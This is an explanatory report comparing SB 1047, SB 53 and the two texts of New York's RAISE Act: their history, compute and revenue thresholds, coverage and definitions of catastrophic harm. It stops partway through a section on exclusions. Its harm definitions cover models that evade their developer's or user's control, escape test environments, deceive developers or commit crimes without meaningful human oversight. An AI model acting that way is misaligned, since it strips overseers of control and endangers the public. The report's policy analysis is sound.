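# How SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act differ in design

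## The three measures and their versions

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are US state measures meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The first two are California bills by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53, a lighter measure, a year later. The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) comes from New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed one text in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the replacement RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

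### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That description is too vague for a statute, because developers and officials could disagree about which models it fits. All three measures therefore start from the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, which a developer can calculate.

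A model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds the model a piece of text, measures how far its prediction was off, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text, called tokens. Each repetition consists of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of them. For the most common type of language model, researchers estimate it with a short formula:

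training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, operations. That is just above 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), the threshold in SB 1047, SB 53 and both RAISE texts.

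Training compute is a total number of operations, which people often confuse with the speed of the machines. SB 1047 used both measures. Its text, reproduced in the AI law research database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a large computing cluster as one that can perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a cluster rated at that speed would take longer.

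Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can forecast it before training begins, and because it tracks cost and, roughly, capability. But it is only a proxy. Better training methods let a new model match an older one with less computation, and legislators can't tell from the operation count where people will use the model or for what. Newsom based his objection to SB 1047 on this weakness.

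### Why states acted first

Congress had passed no law on frontier models when California and New York took up their bills. American states may legislate on public safety unless a valid federal law displaces their rules, which lawyers call preemption. California had a particular stake because most of the major developers are based there, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). SB 1047's opening findings described the state government as having an "essential role" in securing the benefits of AI while avoiding its most severe risks.

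New York's legislature gave a narrower reason in the findings of its 2026 text, which the New York State Senate published as bill S8828. It found that the large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information, and that mandatory, standardised disclosure would fill that gap. The legislature was arguing for making an existing industry practice compulsory, which would require less of developers than SB 1047 did.

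On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first RAISE text, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) sets out the likely legal arguments against state laws, including that disclosure rules compel speech in violation of the First Amendment and that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the White House was also urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. It advises companies that both states' laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

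### From the veto to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. Legislators had amended it heavily that month, so descriptions written in the spring and summer of 2024 often do not match the bill that reached the governor.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and training cost. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

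He then turned to a group of academics and policy experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would disclose how they handle risk, and outside assessment, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system would provide a check on those disclosures. The report also advised against relying on training compute alone to decide which developers a law should cover.

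Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law adopted much of the report's advice on disclosure. It kept the compute threshold, even though Newsom had complained about regulating by size. The requirements for developers whose models cross that threshold changed far more.

### How New York came to have two texts

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. The Senate bill had three versions. The first, S6953, is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March 2025. According to the action list at Open States, a site that tracks state bills, S6953-A followed on 3 June and S6953-B on 9 June. Both houses passed the B version (S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly) on 12 June 2025, and this report calls it the June 2025 RAISE text.

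The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December 2025, after six months of waiting. By long-standing agreement, New York's legislators hold a bill back until the governor asks for it, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. The same article cites a ban on non-compete agreements that passed in June 2023, which the governor called for on 22 December of that year and vetoed.

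A New York governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot edit it. Governors who want changes usually get them through a chapter amendment. Before acting on the bill, the governor negotiates the changes with the legislature's leaders and the sponsor. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill as it passed, and the leaders introduce a second bill containing the changes, which must also pass both houses and be signed by the governor. It is called a chapter amendment because New York numbers each year's new laws as chapters, and the second bill amends the chapter created by the first. The original law stays unchanged until the second bill becomes law, even if everyone involved is committed to the agreement.

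Chapter amendments range from technical corrections to deep cuts, and in this case Hochul wanted a new act. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State New York, 2025) reports that she opened with a proposal copied almost word for word from SB 53 and treated it as her best offer. MultiState says she reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, which criticised the bill for imposing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

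The legislators accepted California's text as the base and won some additions, including a faster deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. Based on that agreement, Hochul signed the June 2025 RAISE text on 19 December 2025. Bores presented the outcome as proof that SB 53 was a first step rather than a ceiling, while City & State called it watered down in a headline. The two judgements are compatible because Bores was comparing the result with California's law, and City & State with the bill that New York's legislature had passed.

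Legislators introduced the chapter amendment, Senate bill S8828, on 6 January 2026. It repealed the entire article that the June 2025 RAISE text had added to the General Business Law and replaced it with a new one. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 as chapter 96 of that year's laws, and its text is the final RAISE Act.

### Eight days in March 2026

Hochul signed the rewrite shortly after the original RAISE text was due to take effect. The June 2025 text, as the New York State Senate published it, was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. The Assembly had passed the chapter amendment on 11 March, but the legislature did not deliver it to Hochul until 20 March, according to the bill history in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and she signed it a week later. One section of the amendment, which took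 effect on her signature, moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

On those dates, the June 2025 RAISE text was in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026. Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026), a copy of the statute in a private legal database, supports the start date. It has the note "Effective March 19, 2026" under a section headed "Scope". Only the June 2025 text has its scope clause at § 1424 (it is § 1425 in the final RAISE Act), so the note must belong to the older text.

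This remains an inference from the dates and the wording. A company that wanted to contest it could argue that the amended clause, which now gives 1 January 2027 as the only starting date, also governs the earlier days. But S8828 contains no language backdating the change, and its effect clause makes the new date operative immediately. The question has little practical importance, because everyone involved had known since December that the text would soon be replaced.

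Neither New York text has been in force since 27 March 2026. The official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the replacement article an effective date of 1 January 2027, the same day the repeal of the old article takes effect.

| Text | Date | Status in October 2026 | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | None |
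| S6953 (New York, first draft) | 27 March 2025 | Superseded before passage | None |
| S6953-A (New York, second draft) | 3 June 2025 | Superseded before passage | None |
| June 2025 RAISE text (S6953-B/A6453-B) | Passed 12 June 2025; signed 19 December 2025 | Replaced | 19 March 2026, until postponed on 27 March 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force | 1 January 2026 |
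| Final RAISE Act (S8828) | Signed 27 March 2026 | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 |

### Telling the texts apart

Many published summaries of the RAISE Act describe a superseded text, and some mix several versions. The versions are easy to confuse because the June 2025 text and the final act share a title and an article number, 44-B, and because much of the commentary appeared between December 2025 and March 2026, when the signed text differed from the agreed text.

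A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine combines an annual audit from the early drafts, a definition of harm from the June 2025 RAISE text, and fines from the deal that became the final RAISE Act. No New York bill contained all three. Alston & Bird, another law firm, gave the effective date as 19 March 2026, which was right for the text Hochul had signed. In the next sentence, the firm described the act as closely tracking California's law, which was true only of the text that later replaced the signed one.

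Cooley's error matters more because it misstates who removed two provisions. The firm says that the "original" act contained an audit requirement and a section protecting employees, and that the 2026 rewrite removed them. Both provisions appear in S6953 and in S6953-A, which the New York State Senate printed on 3 June 2025, but not in S6953-B. The legislature itself had removed them days before the vote and six months before Hochul's bargain, and MultiState reports this order correctly.

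Databases also go out of date. The summary in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* describes provisions that the final RAISE Act replaced, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists the June 2025 RAISE text as enacted. Neither entry gives the rules that will bind developers in January 2027. BillTrack50's summary also misdescribes the older text by presenting the thresholds for training compute and training cost as alternatives, although the bill combined them.

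The quickest way to tell which version of the RAISE Act a summary describes is to check its vocabulary. If it uses the terms "large developers", "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol", it is describing the June 2025 text or one of its drafts. The final Act adopted SB 53's terms "large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "frontier AI framework". A section number alone isn't enough to identify the version, because § 1424 means different things in the June 2025 and final texts.

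## Which models and companies are covered

SB 1047, SB 53 and both RAISE texts start with a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text added a test based on the cost of the computing. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with billions in funding and almost no sales would have faced every duty in the older bills, but it avoids most of the duties in the two enacted laws.

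### The triggers

SB 1047 defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips would still have used the rental price. Under the bill as AGORA reproduces it, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

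SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million match at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If that price halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and only runs above 2 × 10^26 operations would qualify. Cheaper computing would therefore have raised the bill's effective compute threshold. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have no cost test, so cheaper computing widens their coverage by letting more developers afford runs above 10^26 operations.

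Smaller modifications produced what SB 1047 called a "covered model derivative," which the original developer also had to take care over. But a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone had cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safety training was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

The June 2025 RAISE text, in the New York State Senate's print, combined the same two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, but counted only the cost of the final training run. It had no rule on fine-tuning, but it did cover knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

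All the duties in the June 2025 RAISE text fell on "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A developer that had trained one full-size frontier model met both conditions, since such a model cost over $100 million by definition. The spending condition mattered only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled.

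California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier model to be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model built only for protein design would fall outside the law however much computing its training used. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good results). A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because the total exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26.

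A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much computing, so a company can acquire duties before training ends. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The final RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats these definitions almost word for word. Neither act adjusts the $500 million for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts.

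### Duties for all frontier developers and for large ones

| Duty | Who owes it | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
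| Let employees who handle safety risks report dangers, and notify them of their rights | Every frontier developer | Yes | No |
| Write, publish, follow and annually review a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
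| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | Yes | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report contains little about safety. A smaller frontier developer lists its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only a large frontier developer must add what it found when it assessed the model for catastrophic risk.

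In both states, the civil penalties for breaking these reporting and disclosure rules apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under either act. California does, however, let employees sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

### A well-funded laboratory with little revenue

A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and has $20 million in annual revenue might spend $200 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 1047, it would have been the developer of a covered model, subject to every duty in the bill. Under the June 2025 RAISE text, it would have been a large developer. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, because that category depends on revenue, which doesn't include money raised from investors.

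If the laboratory keeps its model in-house, it has even fewer obligations. The transparency report is due only when a model is deployed, which both acts define as making it available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. Only large frontier developers must send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The laboratory would therefore not have to give outsiders a routine account of what its model could do, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, and in California it would have to respect the employee protections.

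The laboratory's ownership can change this result, because the revenue of its affiliates also counts. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. If a large technology company controls the laboratory, the company's revenue moves the laboratory into the upper tier. The revenue of a minority investor without control does not count. Neither act sets a percentage for control, so a laboratory that depends on one large investor for money and computing could dispute which tier it belongs in.

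### A cheap distilled model

SB 1047 would probably not have covered a small model that a company spent $6 million distilling from a frontier model, using far fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of an existing covered model, while distillation usually trains a separate model with its own weights. The small model would not have been a copy of the larger one either, so it would not have counted as a derivative.

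The June 2025 RAISE text classed a distilled model that cost $6 million as a frontier model, since it cost more than $5 million. Whether its developer had any duties depended on the developer's total spending on frontier models. A major laboratory that distilled its own flagship was already a large developer and would have needed to cover the small model as well. A start-up making its first distilled model would have had no duties until its spending on frontier models passed $100 million, which would take 17 models at $6 million each. The clause on distilled models would therefore mainly have stopped established laboratories from releasing cheaper versions of their models outside the rules.

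Legislators dropped distillation from the final RAISE Act, and SB 53 has no rule on it. The operations used to train the larger model don't appear to count towards the distilled model's total, because the added computing must come from modifying "a preceding foundation model" rather than training a new one. A large frontier developer can thus release a distilled model without a transparency report in either state. SB 53 only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, and the final RAISE Act has no such provision.

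The whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models rather than frontier models. They therefore protect an employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer who warns the Attorney General about a dangerous distilled model, even though the company need not publish a report on that model.

### Fine-tuning another company's open model

An open model is one whose developer has published the weights for others to use and alter. Suppose a developer trained one with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the company's status depends on whether the earlier computing counts, and two of the definitions support different answers.

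The definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in "the original training run" and in any later modifications, even if different developers did them. The altered model's total is 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on the model to reach the threshold. This company has used only a fifth of the threshold amount, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

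A regulator could reply that the person must have used whatever amount of computing meets the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. That reading would make the requirement that the person has used the computing nearly redundant. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) also supports the narrower view, since it describes a frontier developer as someone with access to the necessary level of compute. The point remains arguable, and a company close to the threshold would need legal advice.

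If the narrower reading is right, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. This would have happened if the original developer had stopped at 8 × 10^25 operations and the second company had added 3 × 10^25. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised the opposite worry about SB 53, that original developers might be held responsible for other people's modifications. They asked legislators to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such exclusion.

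SB 1047 dealt more clearly with a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. If the fine-tuning used 2 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the altered model would have been a derivative, and the original developer would have remained responsible for taking care over it. At 4 × 10^25 operations, the second company would have become the developer of a new covered model. Under the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, the second company would have had no obligations unless its own training run cost more than $100 million.

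### Universities and New York's territorial limit

SB 53 has no academic exemption, so a private university that trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer. It could also be a large frontier developer, because the $500 million revenue test counts an organisation's gross revenue from any source, and a major university with a hospital can pass that threshold without selling any AI. The university would then need a full frontier AI framework, while a laboratory with $3 billion in funding but revenue below the threshold would not.

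It is less clear whether the California bills cover public universities. SB 1047 and both RAISE texts limit "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, which seems to exclude state universities. SB 53's chapter on frontier models does not define "person".

The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act excluded accredited colleges and universities from the definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research. The final act limits this exemption to institutions "in New York state", so it does not cover a Massachusetts university whose model New Yorkers can use. Neither text exempts a university's commercial work. The final act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium of research institutions that share computing facilities.

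These cases are mostly theoretical for now. The California Assembly committee noted that academic institutions lack the computing power to do research at the scale of the large developers.

Both New York texts apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". The final RAISE Act therefore covers a developer wherever it is based, including California or China, if it offers its model to customers in New York and meets the other tests. The limit matters mainly for unreleased models. A model that a company trains and uses entirely in San Francisco would be outside the act until the company made it available in New York or staff there began running it.

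SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the law does not restrict its scope to developers based in California. A developer can't argue from the wording of SB 53 alone that a model trained outside California is exempt, though the US Constitution limits how far a state may regulate conduct elsewhere.

### How the thresholds can change

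SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency change the bill's compute thresholds. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the agency was to issue regulations updating both the 10^26 figure and the fine-tuning figure, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The regulations would have been binding without another vote in the legislature. The agency could not have changed the cost thresholds. It could have lowered the compute thresholds as training became more efficient, but a dangerous model that cost $30 million to train would still have been exempt.

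An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust its scope by regulation. Legislators removed that power in September 2025, so changing a threshold now requires a new statute. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

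The first recommendations are in preparation. The California Department of Technology asked for public comments on the three definitions by 1 June 2026 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

The department may propose replacing the compute threshold with a test of what a model can do. But it must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this. Those criteria favour compute, because a developer can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

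In New York, the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, will administer the final RAISE Act. Its annual reports, due starting in January 2028, must include any updates it recommends to the act. This clause is broad enough to cover new definitions, although Gluck treats the power to recommend them as unique to California.

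DIGIT may also make rules to implement the act, which could help with open questions such as how a company should count computing that someone else used on an open model. But changing the 10^26 or $500 million threshold in New York will almost certainly take another bill, because the rulemaking section does not mention the thresholds and regulators ordinarily cannot change a number set by statute.

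### How many models and developers exceed 10^26

The most direct estimate comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developers should be smaller, because the leading companies each train several models.

It is difficult to count the covered models precisely because companies often keep their training compute secret. For a related list of models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for models that scored as well as others known to exceed that level (*Models over 1e25 FLOP*). Epoch then estimated their compute, in several cases indirectly because the developer hadn't released enough information. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act won't fill this gap, since neither requires transparency reports to state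 a model's training compute.

New York's DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will give only a partial count of the companies covered, because it will leave out smaller frontier developers and any company that fails to file.

If Epoch's projection is roughly right, the same threshold will cover a very different group of models by 2030. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and presents the annual recommendations as a way to control it. The recommendations can only do that if legislators act on them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* likewise says the value of SB 53 depends partly on California continuing to update its definition of the frontier.

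### Compute and revenue as proxies for danger

Compute has tracked capability because AI has advanced largely through the use of more resources in training. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that, as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less compute to train. A fixed threshold could then cover many ordinary models while missing a small, dangerous one, as Newsom had warned.

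The experts Newsom appointed after the veto advised policymakers to allow changes to both the metrics that determine coverage and the numerical thresholds. Their report cited the EU, where regulators start from a lower compute threshold but can also consider a model's capabilities and number of users. California's annual review partly follows that advice, but the department conducting it can only recommend changes.

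SB 53 originally had a revenue threshold of $100 million, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as a way to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million. The AI developer Anthropic supported the bill and defended its lighter treatment of smaller companies, arguing that they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

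The Chamber of Commerce and the two trade associations replied that the bill should address "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model. They also quoted the governor's experts, who had warned that thresholds based on company size could miss such developers but cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

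Part of the trade groups' objection does not apply to SB 53 as enacted. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, because the revenue test applies only to developers that meet the compute test. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties. DeepSeek is also a weak example for the trade groups, because it became famous for getting strong results with comparatively little computing. Even without the revenue test, SB 53 would not cover such a model if its training stayed below 10^26 operations.

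The objection is much stronger for a small company whose model does exceed 10^26 operations, because revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous such a company's model is or whether the company can comply. Anthropic's point about burdens is persuasive for ten-person start-ups, which cannot pay for a training run of that size without large backers. At the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds, the computing alone costs about $100 million. A company that can pay that much can also afford to write a safety framework, and having few customers does not make its model safer.

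Spending on AI would measure a developer's resources more closely than revenue does. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. A forum post on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes three tiers. Developers above 10^26 operations must provide transparency and incident reports, and heavier duties begin at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The top tier, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would contain roughly five companies. Because the bill keeps a revenue test, the laboratory with $3 billion in funding and $20 million in sales would still avoid the heavier duties.

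## What counts as a catastrophic harm

SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act cover extreme outcomes, such as a biological attack or a billion-dollar theft, and leave everyday harms like biased hiring tools to other laws. SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of RAISE call such an outcome a critical harm, while the two enacted laws, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, use the term catastrophic risk. Each definition combines casualty and dollar thresholds with a list of the kinds of AI involvement that count. The lists matter at least as much as the thresholds, since under the enacted laws a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property is not a catastrophic risk if people directed the model throughout.

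### The definitions compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had the broadest list. A critical harm was any of four things that a covered model or its derivative "caused or materially enabled":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
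- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not define mass casualties, so a court might have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. The weapons item had no dollar threshold, so a radiological device that contaminated a business district and caused $5 billion in damage, but hurt nobody, could have counted only under the last item.

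| Element | SB 1047 | June 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage, rising with inflation | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
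| Must come from a single incident | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime the model commits without meaningful human intervention | On any target, but only without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
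| Model evades control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Catch-all for similar harms | Yes | No | No |

All four texts also list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, this harm counts only if the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the foreseeable and material prospect of a harmful event, so a developer can have one to manage before any harm occurs. A critical harm, the term used in SB 1047, is the event itself. SB 1047's duties could still apply before any harm occurred, because they referred to an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

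The shorter list of crimes in the enacted laws leaves out recklessness. Suppose a model running a chemical plant without supervision ignores repeated alarms and the resulting leak kills 60 people. A human manager who did this might be guilty of manslaughter, which would have satisfied the crime test in SB 1047. It is probably not murder or assault, so SB 53 would cover the leak only if the model had also evaded someone's control. The comparison with human crime is also awkward because murder and theft depend on a state of mind, and none of the texts explains how to decide what a model intended.

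### How California narrowed SB 53

An earlier draft of SB 53, from July 2025, covered more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises that draft, which listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" without requiring the model to act alone. The draft also covered serious or violent felonies by a model with "limited human intervention" and counted losses from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

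By September, legislators had removed assistance with cyberattacks, shortened the list of crimes, replaced "limited" with "no meaningful" oversight, and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the narrower definitions as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. However, legislators also broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

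The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" human oversight affects systems in which a person approves the model's actions. If an employee approves hundreds of actions a day without reading them, oversight is limited, but a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether it is meaningful.

### New York's copy and the reported qualifier

The final RAISE Act uses SB 53's definition almost word for word. The official code (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026) has the same thresholds and three kinds of incident, and the same three exclusions in the same order. Like SB 53, it defines property as "tangible or intangible".

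The third item in New York's statute reads, in full, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", both in the official code and in the chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports as a difference that a model that evades control counts in New York only if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the statute does not contain that condition.

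The quoted words come from the act's next definition, of critical safety incidents, where they limit a clause about models that deceive their developers. In the definition of catastrophic risk, they would be circular. A company that relied on the summary might leave some risks of losing control out of its safety framework. The act instead limits the third item by the size of the harm. A model that escapes a test environment poses a catastrophic risk only if more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage could foreseeably follow.

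Courts in the two states may still reach different results from identical words. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the chapter amendment has no such instruction. New York's penal law also calls the general offence "larceny" rather than "theft", so its courts would have to decide which New York crimes California's term covers. DIGIT's rules could settle some of these points.

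### "Materially enabled" and "materially contribute"

No version defines these phrases. In ordinary usage, enabling a harm means supplying something that made it possible, while contributing to it means being one of several causes. Suppose chemists who already know how to make a nerve agent use a model to plan their work and finish in nine months instead of twelve. The model contributed to any resulting attack, but it is harder to argue that it enabled one. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have the broader wording on this point, although the requirement of expert-level assistance reduces the difference.

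The word "materially" rules out trivial help. SB 1047 lacked it in June 2024, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described the bill as covering harms that a model might cause or "enable". By August, legislators had added "materially" to the definition, but the testing passage still referred to "causing or enabling" a critical harm. Read literally, the bill would have required developers to test for a wider set of harms than they had to prevent.

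SB 53 and the final RAISE Act connect the harm to the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Storage matters if thieves copy the weights from a poorly protected server and use the model to build a weapon that kills people. Even if the developer never released the model, the way it stored the weights may have materially contributed to the deaths.

The June 2025 RAISE text, as the New York State Senate printed it, had an additional test for harms that a human inflicted. Such a harm counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The second condition is demanding because a developer with hundreds of millions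 of users can foresee that somebody will try to misuse its model, yet deny that a successful chemical attack was probable.

In *RTFB*, a blog post supporting the bill, thezvi concluded that a developer would have to have "screwed up" to meet the whole definition. That is a fair reading for weapons, where a human attacker usually stands between the developer and the victims. It fits crimes by a model less well, because those had to happen without meaningful human intervention and the three conditions would rarely apply. The post also treats autonomy and criminality as alternatives, but the bill required both.

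New York dropped the three conditions from the final act but kept a clause that allows a large frontier developer to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. SB 53 has no such clause, but it does not prevent a developer from making the same argument.

### What the definitions exclude

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act exclude information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". The wording changes the result in two situations:

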